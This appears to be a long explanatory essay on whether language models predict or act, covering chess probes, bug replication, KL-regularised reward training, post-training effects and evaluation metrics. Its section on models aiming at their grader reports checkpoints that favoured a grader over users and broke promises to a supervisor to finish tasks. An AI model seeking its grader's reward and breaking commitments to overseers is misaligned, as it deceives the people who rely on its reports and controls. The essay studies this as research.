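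A linear formula could use this network's activations to identify what was on each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy. Another could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, with 90.5% accuracy. The same methods scored 74.7% and 69.3% on an untrained network, so some of the accuracy comes from easy patterns in the data, but the difference between the two networks must come from what the trained one learned.

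Karvonen then altered the activations. When he removed a piece from the network's internal board without changing the list of moves, 92% of the network's next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% when he left the activations alone. To alter the skill estimate, he averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages. The table gives the larger network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win.

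| Start of the game | No change | Higher skill | Lower skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop to 11.9% is weak evidence by itself, because many disturbances would make a network play worse. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more informative, since a random disturbance would rarely make it play better. Karvonen suggests that the network treats 20 random moves as a sign of weak players and continues the game as they would. In support of this, the skill formula classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skilled.

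Titotal objected that a model trained on human games would play like the humans it predicts. Karvonen's network can play like them even though it is able to play better, as Yudkowsky's actress can. The skill estimate fits the "in order to" reading, because players don't need to estimate their own rating to choose a move. The experiment does not show how the network chooses a move once it has the estimate, and it might still copy human methods to do so.

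### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Programmers' mistakes can have a similar effect on a model's code. The 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained further on public code. The paper reports that when a user's code contains subtle mistakes, Codex may suggest code that looks good but is wrong, even though it can write better code.

An exact predictor would do this too. Suppose half of all programmers make a mistake in 2% of their lines and the other half in 20%. Before reading any code, the predictor gives the first line an 11% chance of containing a mistake. If that line contains one, the author is ten times as likely to be from the careless half as from the careful half, and the chance of a mistake in the next line rises to 18%. Giving mistakes a lower probability would make the generated code more useful but the predictions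 less accurate.

A larger model should be better at detecting subtle mistakes, so this explanation predicts a stronger effect in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports this pattern in the Codex results. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance after clean code and after buggy code also grew, so better predictors fell further short of their own ability when assisting with buggy code.

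However, models can also write bad code after a bug without imitating a careless programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models unfinished programs, some of which contained a small change that could cause a bug. With the change, the share of completed programs that passed the tests fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%. But the models often wrote the same completion with and without the change, which suggests that they had not detected it. A model imitating a careless programmer would have changed its continuation. The study also suggests that models sometimes detect the problem but cannot work around it, because well-written code contains few examples of how to do so.

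*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested how well seven models, including GPT-4, completed code at places where programmers had made mistakes. GPT-4 was right 12% of the time, compared with 30% on ordinary code. Across all seven models, 44% of the bugs produced were identical to the historical ones. The models may have memorised some of these, since the old version of a program can remain online after its author corrects it. Others may be mistakes that anyone would be likely to make at that point. The study confirms that models repeat programmers' bugs, but it did not rerun the Codex comparison, which showed that a bug in the prompt made the model write worse code than it could.

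### How a model can outplay the people it learned from

A model trained on weak chess players can also play better than any of them, without anyone changing its activations. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Lichess games, excluding players rated above a set limit. At a temperature close to 0, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings around 1500.

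Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position, 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six worse moves. An exact predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of the others 10%. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but at a temperature near 0, it plays that move every time. This works because people's mistakes differ, as with pooled guesses at the next word.

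The method fails if the players share a mistake. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the model at low temperature falls into it every time and does worse than the players, 40% of whom avoid it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, where every player faces the same positions and contributes equally, a model needs a low temperature to beat the best player. At temperature 1, an exact model's average result is the average of the players' results, so it cannot beat the best of them. In the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This suggests that the model improved more by avoiding occasional blunders than by playing slightly better throughout.

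The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not all of the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the stronger group's moves were indeed less varied. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three groups of players.

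Voting among language models has the same limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Majority voting fits the "via" reading because every good move the model plays is one that many people already considered good. It does not show that the network chooses moves by thinking as players do, because a table of how often people play each move would give the same vote in common positions. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts.

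### Combining what different authors know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways, besides voting, that a model can do better than each of its authors, and tests all three with facts about fictional people and places. In the voting test, each simulated author knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 such authors, GPT-2 got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as the authors.

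A model can also be more accurate than its authors if they mostly write about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each give correct answers 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% across the two fields. If the doctor writes 80% of the medical texts and the lawyer 80% of the legal ones, an exact predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% in both fields. Even at temperature 1, it is more accurate overall than either author. This can happen even when people outside a field share a misconception, provided they write about the subject less often than the experts. In the tests by Abreu and colleagues, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough authors, even though each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

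The last method is to combine facts when no single author knows all of them. One author might know who composed an opera, and another where that composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on separate facts of this kind, along with examples of combined questions that a single author could answer. On questions that needed facts from two authors, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with about 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the separate facts in many ways during training raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the composer's name, its accuracy rose to over 60%.

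This bears on Christiano's proposed comparison between direct answers and written reasoning. The model did better when it could use intermediate steps, which supports the "via" reading for this task. But writing down the composer's name also turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some author could answer, so the improvement may come from dividing the problem rather than from copying how people think. The model could give answers that none of its authors knew, with or without the written step.

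## What training after prediction changes

The assistants people use in 2026 were first trained to predict text and then went through post-training. Part of post-training is still prediction, because developers choose good replies and train the model to predict them. The larger change comes from training by reward, in which the model writes the text itself and a grader scores it.

### From forecast to policy

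Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model samples several replies, and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or another network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely and those in low-scoring replies less likely.

Suppose also that 30% of authors who answer this question write "Sydney". A good base model gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%, which is the chance that the next author will write it. If the grader rewards only the right answer, training pushes this probability towards zero, although authors make the mistake as often as before. The network still outputs probabilities, but they now determine how often the model writes "Sydney" and no longer estimate how often authors do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, or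 training by reward, call a rule for choosing actions, such as these probabilities, a policy.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training on reward alone does nothing to preserve variety in a model's output. If one text has the highest reward, the model maximizes reward by writing that text every time. This is true even if the reward measures exactly what people want, because people can like one greeting best without wanting to hear it every time.

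Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They train the new model to maximise:

average reward − β × KL[new model‖base model]

The number β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the base model. The best possible new model then follows a simple formula, in which Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability of a text = base probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

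In the three-text language, suppose the grader gives "good morning" a reward of 1, "good evening" 0.8 and "bad luck" 0.

| Text | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good morning | 30% | 43% | 73% | 100% |
| good evening | 30% | 35% | 27% | 0% |
| bad luck | 40% | 21% | 0.7% | 0% |

To prove this, we can rewrite the objective as β × log Z − β × KL[new model‖target], where the target is the distribution in the formula. Since Z doesn't depend on the new model, the objective is highest when the new model matches the target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, with an agent's whole run in place of a text.

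A program could produce the same texts without further training. It would draw a text from the base model, keep it with probability e^((reward − 1)/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. With β at 0.2, it would keep "good morning" every time, "good evening" 37% of the time and "bad luck" 0.7% of the time. The best new model therefore gives the base model's prediction for a text that passes this filter. Starting a chess prompt with "White wins" conditions the base model in a similar way. Korbak and colleagues describe the base model as the prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the new model as the updated belief.

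On this reading, a post-trained model is still a predictor, but of texts that authors would write and the grader would approve. It predicts the original authors badly, with an average loss on their texts of 3.61 bits when β is 0.2, compared with 1.57 for the base model.

### Where the conditioning reading fails

The formula describes where training with a penalty would end if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such results "only suggestive" of what happens in practice. It adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. Some developers use no penalty, in which case the base model matters only as a starting point.

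The formula also limits how much training can change the model's probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.2, training can raise the probability of one text relative to another by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. A reply that the base model writes once in a billion attempts would still be very rare. Without a penalty there is no such limit, so training can make the model produce text that the base model would almost never write.

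Even an exact update would condition on the grader's approval, which is a stand-in for quality. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which people comparing texts agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. They also note that a model can learn to exploit the errors of a network trained on such judgements.

Conditioning can also distort forecasts of events that the model doesn't control. In games labelled "White wins", Black's blunders become more likely too. Claude put 88% on heads when tails would have meant helping to poison a water supply. That would fit a model that predicts texts in which things turn out well, but the Assistant's own preferences could produce the same figure.

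### How well post-trained models predict documents

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained further on human preferences. The researchers measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, news and scientific papers. The post-trained versions consistently predicted worse than the base models, even on conversations with chat assistants. They still predicted worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection.

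A model that had only become overconfident would still rank the possible tokens in the right order, just as lowering the temperature leaves the order unchanged. Li and colleagues checked this with a version of Shannon's guessing game. The models had to guess the last word of story passages, and the researchers counted the wrong candidates each model ranked above the right one.

| Llama 2 | Last word right, base | Last word right, post-trained | Wrong guesses, base | Wrong guesses, post-trained |
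|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 68.4% | 56.7% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | 67.6% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

The ranking had become worse as well, although the larger model's first choices hardly changed.

The post-trained models predicted their own writing very well. When continuing their own text, they assigned their top token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for base models. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain than the base models.

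Li and colleagues then collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a post-trained model's replies to the same prompt. The researchers used biologists' software for comparing DNA sequences to line up the replies, and found "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that recurred at the same place in at least a fifth of the replies. Replies about the differences between Python and JavaScript, for example, shared these spans and varied between them. The base model's replies had no such shared structure, even when sampling settings gave both models a similar variety of short phrases.

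They suggest that the anchor spans help the model plan. To write a long, coherent reply, a model has to predict roughly what it will write later, and returning to familiar phrases makes this easier. As evidence, they found that a linear formula could predict upcoming tokens better from a post-trained model's activations than from a base model's. But text full of stock phrases is easier to predict whether or not the model plans. The anchor spans may simply result from reward training, which favours any phrasing that scores well.

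Li and colleagues also argue that a network of fixed size must trade off predicting well against acting well, because planning requires little uncertainty about the future, while prediction requires uncertainty that matches how unpredictable the future is. The experiments fit this argument but do not establish it, since a network might learn to switch between the two tasks depending on the prompt.

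### Random numbers and games

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) ran related tests on the newer Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model's answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time.

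The researchers also asked for ten such numbers in a row. Random sequences most often contain three repeats, and so did the base model's. Only about one random sequence in 650 contains no repeats, but the post-trained versions most often produced sequences with none.

The models then played rock paper scissors and hide and seek against a program with access to their probabilities. In hide and seek, a player who hides at random should escape about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 76% of the time and Meta's post-trained version 31%. In a small comparison of poems, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

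These results are further evidence against the conditioning reading. If every number earns the same reward, the formula leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The preference for 7 must therefore come from graders who liked 7, from the examples of good replies, or from a habit, learned on other tasks, of settling on one answer. One of the four versions was trained only on chosen examples, without reward, and was usually the closest to the base model.

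### Playing the user

A model trained to write as an assistant may also be worse at writing as anyone else. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this for models writing as users. Developers often test an assistant by having another assistant play the user, but real users give incomplete instructions and stop when they have what they need.

The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3 to predict the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They compared the larger of the resulting models, UserLM-8b, with assistants instructed to play a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

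GPT-4o completed 74.6% of programming and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b passed on less of the information the tasks required, which may explain part of the drop. It also added demands of its own in many conversations.

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of their six measures of user behaviour and better on the other three.

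Their perplexity figures also complicate the finding by Li and colleagues. Without further training, the assistant versions of Llama predicted users' messages better than the base versions. Among the models with eight billion parameters, the assistant had a perplexity of 26 and the base model 98. The format of the conversations may have made prediction harder for the base models, because the larger one did much worse than the smaller one. After the researchers trained both kinds of model on users' messages, the ones that started as base models predicted better. This fits the view that a base model can learn either side of a conversation, while an assistant has already specialised in one.

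### When a model aims at its grader

Reward training may also teach a model to work out what the grader will reward and do that. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed about them. They trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, using ordinary next-token prediction. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. Another copy's documents stated the reverse. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate such behaviour. The researchers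 then compared the code the two copies wrote.

Researchers applied the method to four successive saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and even a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

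In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it was given any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not create this behaviour. The documents about honesty largely suppressed it. The researchers checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, but this did not adequately explain the trend.

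A model that behaves this way is still predicting, but it predicts what its grader will reward instead of what an author wrote. The KL formula gives the best model for one fixed grader, but it doesn't describe what that model will do if it starts to predict that the grader will reward something else.

### Reasoning before predicting a token

Some researchers have tried to join the two kinds of training by rewarding models for prediction. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats ordinary training on log loss as a special case of training by reward. Suppose the model draws a next token and receives a reward only if it matches the token in the training text. If the reward is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, the average adjustment to the model is the same as with log loss.

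In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting the next token. The model received a flat reward of 1 when its prediction matched the text, and there was no KL penalty. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason through problems and trained it on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict.

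| Method | Right token, easier positions | Right token, hardest positions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Reasoning first, before the new training | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Reasoning first, after the new training | 45.1% | 23.8% |

Reasoning made the model much worse at prediction until it was trained to reason for that purpose. In one example, the trained model considers which phrases usually follow "we can go over some" in teaching materials. In Christiano's terms, this is thinking "in order to" predict. After training, reasoning improves on direct prediction by only about three percentage points, and it takes far more computation per token.

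A flat reward also trains a different skill from log loss. After "So long and thanks for", the best policy is to answer "all" every time, which gives no probability to "the" or "your". Dong and colleagues report accuracy, so their results do not show whether the model's probabilities improved.

*RLP* (2025) avoids this problem by rewarding a thought according to how much it raises the log-probability of the real next token. For example, a thought that raises the token's probability from 25% to 50% receives a reward of 1 bit. Training therefore still rewards accurate probabilities.

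The new training also helped Dong and colleagues' model answer questions, raising its score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from 68.9% to 71.1%. When the researchers instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, the model's score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. Prediction training can therefore damage a model's ability to act, and the reverse can also happen.

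### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

An agent that can foresee the results of its actions should choose better ones, so several groups have trained agents to predict what they will observe next. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions caused the improvement. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict the result of each action in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. For comparison, they trained one copy on observations from the wrong moments and rewarded another by coin flip.

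| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Right observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on learning anything true about the household. Much of it may come from learning to give usable commands. The untrained model failed to carry out an action on 63% of its steps, while the three trained models failed on 14% to 20%. It is less clear why random rewards would teach this.

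The model trained on the right observations still did best on a single attempt, but it did worst of the three when the researchers stopped listing the available actions. But Che and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reward training. The audit therefore shows only that better performance after prediction training is weak evidence that the predictions caused it, not that prediction is useless to agents.

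### How much guessing comes from prediction?

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the previous version of the test.

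A low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right.

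Prediction training favors guessing, as with the invented date for the village church. But the Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra all began with next-token prediction, so prediction alone can't explain the difference between them. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-percentage-point drop between two versions of Gemini.

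Reward training could cause changes of this size in either direction. Suppose the answer to a question is one of ten equally likely years, so a guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing loses 0.8 points on average, and the model should guess only when it has a more than 50% chance of being right. Readers can't tell from the published rates which scoring rule each developer used.

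## How to describe and test a language model

A statement about a language model can be true of the network that developers train on existing text but false of the assistant they later release. For example, "it predicts text" means something different for each of the four things "it" might refer to.

| What "it" refers to | What "it predicts text" means | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The training task | Developers penalised the network for giving the real next token a low probability | Read how they trained it |
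| The base model | Its probabilities match how often authors write each token | Measure its log loss on new text |
| The model while a program samples from it | It writes each text about as often as authors do | Compare many samples with authors' texts |
| The assistant after post-training | Its probabilities still forecast what authors write | Measure its log loss again |

The claim about training is true even of a base model that predicts badly. Temperature and post-training change the probabilities, so the claims about samples and assistants can be false even when the base model is an exact predictor.

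### Three common sentences

A language model writes one token at a time, and may prepare later words in advance. This is more accurate than saying "it is just autocomplete". Even an assistant writes by choosing from next-token probabilities, but "just" suggests that the network computes nothing beyond the next word. Anthropic tested whether Claude prepares words in advance when it writes rhymes.

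The claim that a language model "imitates humans" is too vague to test until we say who judges the imitation or which population we compare the model with. We could say "after five minutes of text chat, judges pick this system as the human at least half the time", or "its answers to this survey vary as much as those of American adults". Some systems pass the chat test but fail the survey test.

A language model cannot learn from its training text what the text gives no evidence about. For example, if nobody wrote down the results of a long series of fair coin tosses, no model can learn them from text, and its average loss on them will be at least about 1 bit per toss. But a model can become more skilled than the people whose data it was trained on. A chess model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, so it is wrong to say that a model "cannot exceed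 its data" in skill.

### Four questions and four tests

| Question | Test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict text well? | Log loss on text written after its training data ended | Using older text that the model may have memorised |
| Does it write well? | People or programs judge samples of its writing | Forgetting that the sampling settings affect the result |
| Does it respond as people do? | Compare the spread of its answers with the spread of people's | Checking only whether each answer is plausible |
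| Can it do the task? | Count how often it succeeds | Treating one failure as the limit of its ability |

A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a model that writes noise 99% of the time can still have a low log loss.

Suppose a survey asks why summer is warmer than winter and offers two answers: the Earth is closer to the Sun, or the Earth's axis is tilted. The tilt is the right answer, and the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. Suppose 70% of people choose the wrong answer. We give the question to a base model that predicts the survey results exactly, and to an assistant that gives the right answer 99% of the time.

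| Test | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: log loss on people's answers | 0.88 bits | 4.66 bits |
| Writing: judges check that the answer is clear and fluent | Passes | Passes |
| Imitation: statistical distance from people's answers | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ability: right answers | 30% | 99% |

The base model is a perfect predictor of what people will say but a poor teacher. At a temperature close to 0, it always gives the answer people are most likely to give, which is wrong. How well it does at writing depends on the judges' instructions. If the judges also check facts, 70% of its samples fail.

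### Comparing log loss across models

Developers often report log loss per token, or perplexity. Both depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ to the same passage of 1,000 bytes. (A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a plain English letter takes up one.) Each model's total loss is then 800 bits.

| Model | Tokens in the passage | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
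|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 200 | 4.0 | 16 | 0.8 |

The models predict the passage equally well, but model B has a much higher perplexity because its loss is averaged over fewer tokens. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model is given text in a script it was not trained on. The tokeniser breaks the text into very small pieces, possibly single bytes, which lowers the perplexity even though the model has learned nothing about the language.

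Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out is the same for every tokeniser. To convert a published figure from bits per token, we multiply it by the number of tokens and divide by the number of bytes. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) justifies this conversion by noting that splitting a text differently does not change how much information it contains. Comparisons between languages need more care because a Hindi letter takes up three bytes.

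Even for the same text, bits per byte measures the model and its tokeniser together. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. If its tokens are the 256 possible bytes, its loss is 8 bits per byte. If it has 32,768 tokens that average four bytes each in the text, its loss is 15 bits per token, or 3.75 bits per byte. Neither network has learned anything, but the larger vocabulary already includes some knowledge of the language, because it contains common sequences of letters.

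A lower bits-per-byte figure also does not necessarily mean better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared versions of one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation, on maths problems, was −0.30.

They explain this by dividing the loss on a correct answer into three parts. Suppose a model replies to the summer question with an explanation a quarter of the time and with something irrelevant otherwise. Half its explanations mention the tilt, and an eighth of those use the exact words of the reference answer. The loss on the reference answer is then 6 bits: 2 for giving an explanation, 1 for mentioning the tilt, and 3 for using the exact words. Only the 1 bit for mentioning the tilt concerns whether the model gets the question right. In tests on 49 released models, most of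 the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from whether the model responded in the expected form.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no single score can measure both whether a model is correct and whether it predicts text exactly. Suppose two models always give the right explanation, but one writes "the axis is tilted" 90% of the time and "the tilt of the axis" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. A test of correctness must give them the same score. A test on which only an exact predictor can get the top score must give them different scores, because at most one of them can match how often the people who wrote the text use each phrase.

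*DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova et al., 2026) proposes a check on a model's probabilities that does not require knowing the entropy of the text. The method arranges the possible next tokens along a line from 0 to 1, most probable first, and gives each a segment as long as its probability. After "So long and thanks for", "all" covers 0 to 0.44 and "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77. The method then picks a random point within the real next token's segment. Over a long text sampled from the model at temperature 1, these points spread out evenly, so points from human text would also spread out evenly if the model were an exact predictor of human text.

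In a test on news articles with a small model, OPT-125m, unusually few points fell in the last 5% of the line because the model gave too much probability to tokens that people rarely use. But an even spread would not prove that a model predicts as well as possible. A model that gave everyone a 70% chance of getting the summer question wrong could pass, even if it ignored a note that the next person was an astronomer.

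### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Researchers can find out whether a model knows some grammar by reading its probabilities or by asking it. For the beginning "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", or quote the beginning in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods on six models, including one of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models, trained only on prediction.

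A model that understood the question and could report its own probabilities would give the same result whether we asked it or read the probabilities directly. Hu and Levy's tests also covered plausible endings and the choice between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction. A model can therefore give a wrong answer about a grammatical rule that it follows when it predicts text. Hu and Levy compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

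A later study found the opposite for assistants. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models forecast groups of people's answers to multiple-choice questions. For models with post-training, asking for percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", worked much better than reading the probabilities of the answer letters.

The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. An assistant's probabilities for the summer question show which answer it will give, and 99% for the tilt is a very poor forecast of the survey. But if asked how common the mistake is, the same assistant may estimate that 70% of people make it. A base model's probabilities are its forecast. Testers can't always choose between reading a model's probabilities and asking it. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities.

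### Writing an answer and recognising one

People usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested whether this is also true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising articles and continuing conversations, the models first wrote answers and then tried to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. Human judges often preferred GPT-4's answers to those written by people, for reasons such as their greater length and more elegant style.

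GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were about something else, but it was right only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate even then. The models also made mistakes about their own writing. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

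Part of the gap comes from the tests. A writer can avoid anything difficult, but someone setting a multiple-choice question can pick wrong answers that are hard to rule out. This does not explain why people did better with the same choices.

These results are from 2023 and may not apply to current models. They did not hold for all models even then, since language models beat neuroscientists at recognising the real abstract in BrainBench. However, the researchers inferred the models' choices from perplexity instead of asking for them. A test of writing should therefore not replace a test of judgement, and the way testers collect the judgement can affect the result.

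### Passing as a person

In the Turing test, proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2025, in which 284 students and online workers played 1,023 five-minute games. Some models received only background information, such as recent news, and brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

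| System | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the network. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. In a repeat of the experiment with 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, both with the persona prompt. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has also passed the test in Finland.

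Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so it passed the test, but it didn't match people exactly. An exact imitator of the human participants would win about half its games. A judge who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time, so its conversations differed from people's. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human, and some real people fit that idea badly.

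Judges were also especially accurate when they decided a player was human because the player didn't know something. To pass, a model often has to hide what it knows, so the test rewards different behaviour from a test of ability.

### Standing in for a population

Companies and researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey participants. A convincing individual is not enough for this, because the answers also have to vary as people's do. Hu and colleagues combined 20 sets of human answers, on subjects from moral dilemmas to personality, and scored 45 models by how much closer they came to the real percentages than an even split would:

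score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

An exact forecast scores 100 and an even split scores 0. On the summer question, an even split is 0.2 away from people's answers. If we took the assistant's own 99% for the tilt as its forecast, that forecast would be 0.69 away and score −245. In practice, the benchmark divides by the average distance for a whole set of questions, which prevents extreme scores on questions where people split almost evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Having models reason before they answered made little difference.

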